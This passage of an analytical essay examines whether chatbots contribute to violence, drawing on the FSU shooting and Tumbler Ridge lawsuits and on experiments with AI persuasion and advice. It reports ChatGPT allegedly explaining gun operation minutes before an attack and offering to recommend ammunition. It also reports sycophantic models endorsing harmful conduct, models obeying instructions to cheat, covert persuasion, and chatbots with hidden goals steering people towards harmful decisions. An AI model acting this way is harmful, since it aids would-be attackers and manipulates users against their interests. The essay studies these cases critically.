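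Allen (2025), who studies extremism, expects that much the same may be true of chatbots. *You Talkin' to Me?* discusses the chatbots on Character.AI that imitate murderers. Allen sees no "generalisable, straight line" from talking to them to committing violence, and thinks many users are curious or belong to the old subculture of people fascinated by killers. He recalls that John Hinckley Jr. shot President Reagan to impress an actress in the film *Taxi Driver*, although many other people watched the film without shooting anyone.

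The comparison with games becomes much weaker when the user has stated a plan. A game has no information about what the player intends to do, and it shows the same scenes regardless. A chatbot receives the plan in words, and its reply is about that plan and the person in it. A letter from a friend would be a closer parallel. Allen accepts much of this. He says that personalised mirroring distinguishes a chatbot from a film, and that radicalisation by chatbot, though exceedingly rare, is far more likely than violence inspired by *Taxi Driver*. This is his judgement, since nobody has measured either probability.

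Threat assessment practitioners are more worried. Mother Jones (2026) reported that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use for a struggling person to move from violent thoughts towards action, and cited Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver. Practitioners like her see the dangerous cases, but they rarely meet users who typed something violent and then calmed down without acting on it.

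The video-game research is also mostly about average players. The average effect can be zero even if a few people are harmed, especially if the same product calms others. The earlier panics are still a reason to be cautious about early studies. Freethink suggests deciding in advance what evidence would show that AI is or isn't a problem, then insisting on decent samples, clinically validated measures and non-trivial effects. That is a fair demand, and companies could help to meet it. When a company makes its chatbot less agreeable for everybody on the same day, researchers could compare what happened to users who disclosed harmful plans just before the change with what happened to those who did so just after.

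### Who chooses the act

A chatbot's software calculates likely words without wanting anybody to die, and a person then decides whether to pick up a weapon. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the principle behind this argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that when someone makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to do harm, people ordinarily trace the harm back to that choice and no further.

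Users also choose what kind of conversation to have. OpenAI makes this point about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. On this account, she was looking for a chatbot that would go along with her. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. After a run of cautious replies, she wrote that she did not like the newer versions and would use another company's AI. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

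Her complaint can also be read as evidence against this view. If she disliked the newer versions because they were cautious, the older ones may have been more obliging. And if that caution made her leave, then a chatbot's replies do affect what users do, at least whether they keep using it.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has attacked the argument from agency. According to NPR, he said that if a person had given Ikner the same answers, his prosecutors would charge that person with murder. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because someone who answers a stranger's questions without suspecting anything is not normally guilty of murder. Uthmeier therefore needs to show that Ikner's plan was apparent from the conversation, which OpenAI denies.

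A chatbot has no intentions, but the people who built it may still be to blame for harm, just as a manufacturer may be to blame for a crash caused by a faulty brake. Blaming the company does not mean blaming the user less. If a barman keeps serving a man whose car keys are on the counter, the man is fully responsible for driving home drunk, and the barman has also done something wrong. In its filings, OpenAI argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the Tumbler Ridge suits because the shooting involved local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That argument was about where to hold the trial, but it is hard to see why responsibility could extend to a school and never to a software company.

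Hart and Honoré's principle also applies only to a free and informed choice. Sewell Setzer was 14, and Stein-Erik Soelberg, according to the lawsuit, believed that his mother was watching him. The judge found Chail's responsibility significant despite his psychosis, so illness doesn't always remove it. But the argument from agency is weakest for the users who seem most at risk.

### Comfort and restraint

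Many people say that chatbots help them. In the US survey of adolescents and young adults, 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, though most of them rated it "somewhat" rather than "very" helpful. Techdirt quotes an anonymous user who felt able to tell ChatGPT about being suicidal without anybody calling the police. "It saved my life," the user says. If companies responded to lawsuits by ending such conversations, users like this one would lose something they value.

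Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, in what is probably the best study of whether a chatbot can stop people from harming themselves. About 3% of them, or 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* That is a lot of people for one survey, and their reports are at least as direct as most of the evidence that chatbots cause harm.

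The study has serious limits, however. It relied on users' own accounts. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and without a comparison group the study can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. It also surveyed people who were alive and still using Replika, so anyone the chatbot had badly harmed was less likely to be included. The review discusses this result alongside another study, which tested 29 commercially available chatbots and found that none responded adequately to a crisis.

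Patients at a German university clinic gave a much less favourable account. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that 82 of 121 people seeking psychotherapy who had used a chatbot in a personal crisis found it unhelpful. This sample may also be skewed, but in the opposite direction, because people whose chatbots had helped them enough might never have gone to the clinic.

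The argument from benefit is also hard to reconcile with the rest of this view. If a chatbot's words can persuade someone to stay alive, it is difficult to insist that they are only words and could never persuade anyone to do harm. Chail said that a message from Sarai made him give himself up. A defender of chatbots who quotes that message also has to take seriously the ones that approved of his plan. The benefits matter a great deal to whether such products should exist, but much less to whether a particular reply was acceptable, just as a hospital's good record doesn't excuse giving one patient the wrong drug.

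### What the view must concede if a log contains encouragement

OpenAI's defence in the Florida case includes the factual claim that ChatGPT did not encourage the shooting. If the chat log showed that it had, the company could no longer say that it merely supplied public facts. Techdirt, which is otherwise sympathetic to chatbot companies, accepts that people can reasonably expect chatbots to avoid encouraging suicide. That expectation should be at least as strong when the intended victim is someone else.

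Defenders of this view could still ask to see the whole chat log, and they would often be right to. Freethink points out that news reports about Setzer repeatedly quoted one ambiguous line from his Character.AI chatbot, although the same message also told him, "Don't even consider that!" OpenAI similarly accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Van Rootselaar, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. A violent story is not encouragement in itself, but it would matter whether these stories were about something she had said she wanted to do.

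Totals can also mislead, because the figure of 1,800 refusals leaves out the prompts that ChatGPT answered. Refusing a request also does less than trying to dissuade the user. The 500 recommendations of professional help are better evidence for the company, but a friend who urged a man to see a doctor on 500 evenings and told him to go ahead on the next would still have to account for that advice. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny what the chatbot is said to have written.

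A chat log containing encouragement would not prove that the chatbot caused the act, as Chail's case shows, but the company would have to admit that the chatbot should not have replied that way. If the log showed that the user hesitated, received an approving reply and then went ahead, the company could no longer rely on general facts about selection and base rates. It would need evidence that this particular user had already made up his mind.

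## How a chatbot's advice differs from looking something up

A gunman opened fire around the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee just before noon on 17 April 2025. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) identifies the dead as Tiru Chabba, 45, a regional vice president of a catering company, and Robert Morales, 57, who coordinated campus dining. Police detained Ikner, a 20-year-old student who had been using ChatGPT for about a year.

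Uthmeier, the attorney general, said that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice to the shooter", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT's replies to Ikner were factual and that anyone could have found the same information in public sources.

Whether a chatbot's answer is called advice or information has legal consequences. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. To counsel someone is to advise them. OpenAI has told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

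No jury has heard the evidence yet. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to the Associated Press' *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The trial was due to start in November 2025 but has been postponed several times and is now due in June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026). Court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence, NPR reported.

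### What Ikner asked

The state attorney's office has released far more of the chat log than that. The Florida Phoenix obtained more than 13,000 messages dating back to March 2024, and Orlando Weekly carried its report. Most of the subjects the report describes are ordinary. Ikner asked about things like haircuts and losing weight almost every day. Several times a month, he uploaded pictures of himself or his clothes and asked whether he looked fat or what he should wear.

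The suspect in the Florida State University shooting wrote to ChatGPT about loneliness, rejection and suicide. ChatGPT told him that it couldn't diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression and then recommended professional help, according to *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), by the Orlando television station WKMG. WKMG found that ChatGPT's replies to his questions about suicide often switched between concern for him and the kind of clinical answer that a web search might return.

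In other messages, Ikner asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and past school shootings. The night before the attack, he wrote that God had given up on him.

About two hours before the shooting, he asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" He then asked how much news coverage shootings get, what happens to the people who commit them, when the student union was busiest and how certain guns work. ChatGPT answered all of his questions, including the last one, about operating a gun, which he asked three minutes before the first shots.

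According to Central Florida Public Media, investigators summarising the ChatGPT log said Ikner asked for the best time and place on campus to kill the most people. The question WKMG quotes from the log is only about when the student union was busiest. If Ikner typed the first version, ChatGPT helped with a plan he had stated outright, and OpenAI's description of its answers would be badly misleading. The investigators added the purpose with hindsight if he typed only the second.

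### What turns an answer into advice

A guidebook gives information about a mountain path, such as its length and steepness. A guide gives advice when he sees a walker limping and tells him to take the cable car instead. The guide may know nothing about the path that isn't in the book, but he has applied what he knows to one person's situation and recommended what that person should do.

Six features can make an answer more like advice. None is essential, since a stranger can give good advice without asking any questions, but an answer with all six is very hard to describe as mere information. The table shows how strongly each feature is usually present in four sources of answers.

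| Feature | Search engine | Librarian | Friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the answer to the person | A little, using location and past searches | If the reader explains their situation | Yes, from long acquaintance | Yes, using whatever the user has typed or uploaded |
| Knows the purpose | Only if the query contains it | Often asks | Usually knows or guesses | If the user states it, or earlier messages imply it |
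| Recommends one option | Ranks many pages, and may now summarise them | Recommends sources, and is wary of personal advice | Freely | Freely |
| Carries earlier disclosures forward | Rarely in any visible way | Rarely | Yes | Within a conversation, and partly between conversations |
| Asks follow-up questions | Suggests related searches | Yes | Yes | Often, usually with an offer of more help |
| Speaks from a relationship of trust | No, though people may trust the tool | Professional trust | Personal trust | Sometimes, after long use |

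A chatbot can resemble any of the other three, depending on how someone uses it. A person who opens ChatGPT once to ask for a museum's opening hours is using it much like a search engine. For a year, Ikner had been asking it about his hair, his faith and his love life, which is closer to how people talk to a friend.

### How the Florida exchanges compare

Some of ChatGPT's replies fitted Ikner's situation closely. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that Ikner uploaded photographs of guns and ammunition, and that ChatGPT identified them and explained how those particular guns worked. With an ordinary web search, he would have had to identify the guns himself and then find the right manual. The answer about the student union was much less personal. He named the building, and ChatGPT told him when it was busy, as it would have told a first-year student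 hoping to avoid a queue.

The two sides disagree most about whether Ikner's purpose was apparent. OpenAI denies that it was, but Joshi alleges in the complaint that the conversations taken together would have led "any thinking human" to see that an attack was imminent. In the questions quoted by WKMG and Orlando Weekly, Ikner never says he means to shoot anyone. But he asked them within about two hours, starting with the public reaction to a shooting on his own campus and moving on to how to handle a gun.

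How certain ChatGPT needed to be depends on what it was supposed to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten million is about to commit a shooting on a given day, and that such a user is 100,000 times as likely as anyone else to ask this series of questions. About one in 100 of the people who ask them would then be planning a shooting. That probability is weak grounds for sending police to a student's home, but it is high enough to justify declining to explain how a gun works or asking the student what is going on. The replies could therefore have been wrong even if OpenAI is right that nobody could have known.

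Orlando Weekly quotes one message that comes very close to a recommendation. After a question about ammunition, ChatGPT asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and offered to help recommend the right kind of gun or ammunition. This is how a shop assistant talks to a customer, and OpenAI's phrase "factual responses" does not describe it. The published extracts do not make clear what Ikner replied, so the offer may have come to nothing. If the complaint is right that he took the guns from his stepmother, he had little use for help in choosing one.

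ChatGPT's question about purpose was also a missed opportunity. Librarians ask a few questions, called a reference interview, to find out what a reader needs, and a gun dealer might ask about purpose to decide whether to sell. ChatGPT asked only so that it could help more. Joshi alleges that OpenAI designed it to ask such questions to keep users engaged, though a chatbot trained to be helpful would probably ask the same thing.

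ChatGPT was inconsistent in using what Ikner had told it earlier. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT a few days before the shooting that he was struggling with his mental health, and its supportive reply mentioned that he had recently become a Christian. Orlando Weekly describes an occasion when it appeared to lose track of the age of a girl he was talking to online. Joshi argues that if ChatGPT could recall his conversion, it could also have connected his despair, his interest in school shootings and his questions about the campus.

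Chatbot software usually retrieves only the saved notes that seem relevant to the new message. A message about despair would probably bring up a note about the user's faith. A question about when a building is busy might bring up nothing, even if the user's earlier messages suggested danger. A friend who knew the same things would be alarmed by the question, but the chatbot might miss the danger unless engineers had built a separate system to look for it across the whole history.

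The last feature is trust. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner and formed a "friendship" with him, and his daily questions about his appearance suggest that he cared about its opinion. Trust matters little for an answer he could easily have checked, such as when a building is busy. It would matter much more if ChatGPT had told him what to think of himself or of violence. Joshi alleges that it did, by endorsing his view that he was sane and rational and by helping to convince him that change can require violence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged anything harmful.

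The replies the complaint quotes at length do not settle this. They describe how the media, politicians and the public respond to shootings, and none expresses approval of a shooting. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* says ChatGPT "appears to give factual responses" to the questions from the last few hours.

Based on the published messages, "significant advice" overstates the answer about the student union, and "factual responses" understates the offer to recommend a gun. The replies about the guns in the photographs fall between the two. They were presumably accurate, but telling someone only facts can still be advice if he needs those facts for what he is about to do.

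### What the user could have found anyway

OpenAI refers to public sources to argue that the user could have got the same thing as easily without the chatbot. If he could have, the answer probably made little difference to what happened.

The argument holds fairly well for most of what Ikner asked that day. A student at the university could have learned when the union was busy by walking past it. Newspapers have written at length about how the country reacts to school shootings. Manufacturers publish manuals for their guns, and according to Schneider, Ikner was the stepson of a sheriff's deputy. Even his final question may have had little effect on the outcome. According to Joshi's own complaint, the gun Ikner had asked about failed to fire, and he went back to his car for another.

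Public information isn't always easy to use, though. A particular person might not have found it, recognised that it mattered and understood it in time. Ikner had only minutes left when he asked his last question. If he had typed the same words into a search engine, he might have got a page of links or a long video instead of one direct answer.

A person is also less likely to find everything he needs when a task requires several pieces of information. Suppose a project depends on five public facts, and someone working alone has an 80% chance of finding and correctly understanding each. If the chances are independent, he gets all five about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If a chatbot raises the chance for each fact to 95%, he gets all five about 77% of the time, which is more than twice as often, even though every fact was available without the chatbot.

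Under a 2009 executive order, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not. A chatbot also makes a compilation when it selects the relevant facts and puts them in order. This probably matters less in the Florida case than it would for a technically difficult crime, because Ikner's questions were simple and he seems to have put them in order himself.

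According to WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats*, Uthmeier argued that ChatGPT may have helped the suspect, Ikner, to plan, as well as reflecting his thinking. The order of the messages would be useful evidence of this. If ChatGPT raised something Ikner had not thought of and his next question followed up on it, then it contributed to the plan in a way that a reference book could not. In the published exchanges, ChatGPT sometimes gave more than he had asked for. For example, when he asked about news coverage, it listed several circumstances that attract more of it, and he then asked about his own university.

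That exchange is the best evidence in the published log for Uthmeier's view, though it is far from conclusive. The first question of the day had already named the university. An article about how the media treat shootings could have contained the same list, but the user would have had to find the article and apply the list to Florida State himself, whereas ChatGPT confirmed for him that it applied.

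Encouragement is much harder to look up. A man can search for reasons to hate his colleagues and find thousands of pages, but none were written by someone who has heard his story. A chatbot can respond to him personally, telling him that he is right to be angry and that his plan makes sense. Some online forums also encourage would-be attackers, so personal encouragement was available before chatbots existed. But to get it, he would have to find the forum, win over its members and risk one of them reporting him, whereas a chatbot is already on his phone.

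Joshi's allegations about endorsement could therefore be more damaging to OpenAI than the answer about the student union, although that answer has had much more publicity.

The argument that information was available elsewhere concerns the effects of providing it, and has little bearing on whether someone behaved well in doing so. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man who has just threatened to burn down a house can't excuse himself by saying the man could have bought it at the garage across the road. To answer this criticism, OpenAI has to rely on its other claim, that it could not have known what Ikner planned.

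The comparison with search is also becoming less clear because search engines now produce AI answers. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. The searches that trigger summaries may differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Even so, people who look something up are increasingly likely to read a single answer written by a language model.

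### Experiments comparing chatbots with web search

Researchers have tested whether people behave differently when they get information from a chatbot instead of a search engine. The participants asked about harmless subjects such as gardening, health or politics, so the results bear only indirectly on violence. They are still useful for checking whether people treat a chatbot's answer as something more than a search result, as critics assume, or whether the two are interchangeable, as OpenAI assumes in its defence.

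The evidence on trust is mixed. In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), Xu, Feng and Chen randomly assigned 95 people to do research tasks with either a ChatGPT-like tool running on GPT-3.5 or a tool resembling Google Search. The chatbot group finished faster and did about as well overall, but did worse when they had to check facts. They rated the quality of the information higher than the search group did, yet the two groups reported similar levels of trust.

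People's response to a wrong answer is a better test of their trust than a questionnaire. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had participants research products with either a conventional search engine or a tool based on a language model. The two groups made similarly accurate decisions when the model's information was reliable, but those using the model tended to accept its errors when it was wrong. Highlighting the doubtful parts of the answer in colour helped them notice the errors, which suggests that they were willing to check but had seen no reason to.

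Conversation can also make searching more one-sided. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research contentious topics with either a conventional search engine or a conversational system built on OpenAI's technology. In the first experiment, with 115 participants, those using the conversational system asked more questions that favoured the opinion they already held. In the second, with 223 participants, this bias was worse when the chatbot shared the person's opinion.

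This experiment comes closest of all these to the worry about a person with a grievance. It suggests a loop in which a user asks a leading question, gets a sympathetic answer and then asks a more leading question. However, the participants were forming views about public policy over a short session, and asking a biased question is very different from deciding to hurt someone. Ikner's questions on the day of the shooting were mostly requests for plain facts, so the loop, if there was one, would have to appear in his earlier messages about himself and about political violence.

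Two studies found that people learn less deeply from chatbots. In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (2024), Stadler, Bannert and Sailer asked 91 university students to research whether the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, using either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task less mentally demanding but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations.

Melumad and Yun's *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In one, people used ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT put in less effort and wrote shorter, less original advice, which readers were less inclined to follow. The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, and when Melumad and Yun compared Google's AI summaries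 with its ordinary links. They concluded that people learn more when they have to find and combine the information themselves.

Shallow learning could hinder or help a person planning harm. He might understand less of what he was doing and make more mistakes. He may also have to come back with more questions, which gives the chatbot more chances to detect what he is planning. But if a task needs only the answer, not an understanding of it, the chatbot has saved him work.

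*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, using several models. Participants who talked to a chatbot about political issues got better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as those who searched the internet. This does not contradict Melumad and Yun, because recognising a true statement takes less understanding than writing good advice.

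In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

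Much of the models' knowledge didn't help, because users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. On this evidence, a chatbot's ability to tailor an answer to someone's situation may add less in practice than the table above suggests. GPT-4o was also the model most ChatGPT users had in April 2025, so this result is closer to Ikner's time than the results of the GPT-3.5 experiments.

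Companies have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, which may be better at drawing out missing details and so more helpful. The participants also had no history with the chatbots they used and no reason to care about a chatbot's opinion of them. Ikner, by contrast, had told ChatGPT about being lonely, rejected and suicidal before he asked it about guns. Researchers could test whether that kind of history makes people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. They could recruit people who already confide in a chatbot and randomly assign them to receive the same recommendation from that chatbot, an unfamiliar one or a web page.

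## Whether talking to a chatbot changes what people intend to do

To test directly whether chatbots cause violence, researchers would have to recruit people who wanted to hurt someone, give a random half of them a chatbot designed to express approval of their intentions, and compare how many people each group hurt. No ethics committee would allow this. The researchers would also have to intervene if a participant disclosed a real plan, which would ruin the comparison.

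Serious violence is also too rare to study with an ordinary experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 commits a serious attack in a year and that a chatbot doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group.

These studies measure behaviour that is milder and more common than serious harm. Some measure attitudes, or intentions such as whether a person means to apologise. Others record small real choices, such as how much of a bonus people give to charity or whether they cheat for money. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a way of warning people about manipulative chatbots, advises researchers to avoid anything that would do participants lasting harm. That is plainly right, but it means researchers have to use an unkind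 letter or a lie about a dice roll as a proxy for much worse behaviour.

### Agreeable advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran the experiment closest to the case of a person with a grudge. They asked 800 American adults to recall a real quarrel, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds of messages.

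Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a version of the chatbot told to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one told to treat their actions as unreasonable and unacceptable. In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people.

Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to make amends by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their behaviour.

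In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel that someone had described on an online forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read either an approving or a disapproving reply. Those who read an approving reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read a disapproving one, by 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

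The effect was smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. If so, the effect might be even smaller for someone who has been angry for months.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI system had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but approval in the reply affected both groups about equally.

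The main weakness of all three experiments is that they had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so the disapproving chatbot could have caused the whole difference by dissuading people, while the approving one had no effect. They left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, which suggests that a chatbot that merely fails to object may come across as agreeing.

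In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot to strengthen people's political views, weaken them or talk about something else. The weakening conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the strengthening conversations had no detectable effect.

If quarrels work the same way, there is less reason to think that a chatbot's approval strengthens a harmful intention, and its failure to object becomes more important. But politics may be a poor guide to quarrels. Most people have often heard others agree with their politics, so a chatbot's agreement adds little. Someone describing a private grievance for the first time may never have heard anyone take his side.

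Cheng and colleagues also checked whether chatbots on the market behave like their approving version. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful conduct, such as lying or forging a signature. Of the replies that took a clear side, 47% endorsed the user.

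That last figure sounds worse than it is because a typical model took a clear side on only about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

### Advice to cheat

Cheng and colleagues mostly measured what people said they would do. Economists can measure actual cheating with a simple task in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports average 3.5 across a large group, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

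Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used this task with 1,817 people. Reporting a one earned £0.50 and reporting a six earned £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of participants were paid. Before reporting, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of the advice came from people and some from GPT-J, a small early language model. A comparison group read no advice.

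Dishonest advice increased cheating, and honest advice did not reduce it. Advice from GPT-J had as much effect as advice from people, whether or not participants knew the source. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports much the same result from an earlier experiment with the even older GPT-2, in which people rolled dice in pairs.

Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to break a rule can give people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. This fits the worry that a chatbot could give permission to a user who has half decided to hurt someone. Advice to be honest failed, which is also discouraging if we hope that a few sensible words from a chatbot will stop such a user. But participants read one fixed text rather than having a conversation, and the only loss was money from a research budget.

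In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that software could report the die rolls for people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants could instruct the software by specifying the number to report for each roll, choosing examples of honest or dishonest players for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

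According to Scientific American, about 5% of people were dishonest when they reported their own die rolls, compared with 88% when they used a dial to set a goal for software that reported the rolls for them. The dial let people profit from a lie without stating it themselves.

In a version of the experiment with language models, people did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked human helpers to. But the models were far more likely than humans to obey an instruction to cheat outright. Köbis and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually did not end it.

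These results are weak evidence on whether a chatbot can change an intention, because the participants wanted the money from the start. They are more relevant to facilitation. A human helper sometimes refuses a bad request, and someone who relies on a machine instead loses that check. But the dial worked by distancing people from the lie, and a man who plans to attack his supervisor has no such distance because he has to do it himself.

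### Moral judgements

A chatbot might also change what a person thinks is wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how acceptable the actions in various scenarios were. They discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and four with a chatbot without such instructions.

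Their judgements moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which are very large effects. Two weeks later, the effects had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. The participants did not realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable. Their judgements about scenarios they had discussed with the other chatbot did not change.

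A study of 53 people can easily exaggerate an effect. The effect of one short conversation also grew with time, which is odd because most persuasion fades. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Participants changed their minds about how wrong an action was, but not about how much punishment it deserved, so even a large change in moral judgement may not affect what someone wants done to a wrongdoer.

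### Open persuasion

The largest experiments are about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. In its experiments on opinion, 4,055 people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The persuasive models included GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6.

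The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and had time to research them. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than they did. A coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI narrowed but did not close the gap.

The models were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. Their replies averaged almost 300 words and came with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

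Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a real choice by giving 2,888 people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. After five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

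If a user confides in a chatbot every night, such effects would have little time to fade. But this research also suggests that much of the persuasion comes from making many claims in a conversation, so a chatbot that answers a grievance with two sympathetic sentences would have to persuade in some other way.

### Covert persuasion in daily use

Participants in those experiments had agreed to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

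For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also measured what share of people would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted that share by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

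This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the relevant sentences usually totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than others.

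Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that chatbots' impressive results in studies have not carried over to the real world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this for politics, and it should reassure anyone who fears that a company could shift a country's political views by giving its chatbot a hidden instruction.

The result for the covert assistant is much less reassuring about the clerk who wants to hurt his supervisor. That assistant had to wait for an opening, whereas the clerk brings up his supervisor every night and wants to talk about nothing else. In that respect his conversations are more like those with the open chatbot, but that chatbot argued against what people thought, and his probably agrees with him.

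### Chatbots told to manipulate

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Researchers have begun to test manipulation by giving chatbots hidden goals.

According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots were not told which tactics to use.

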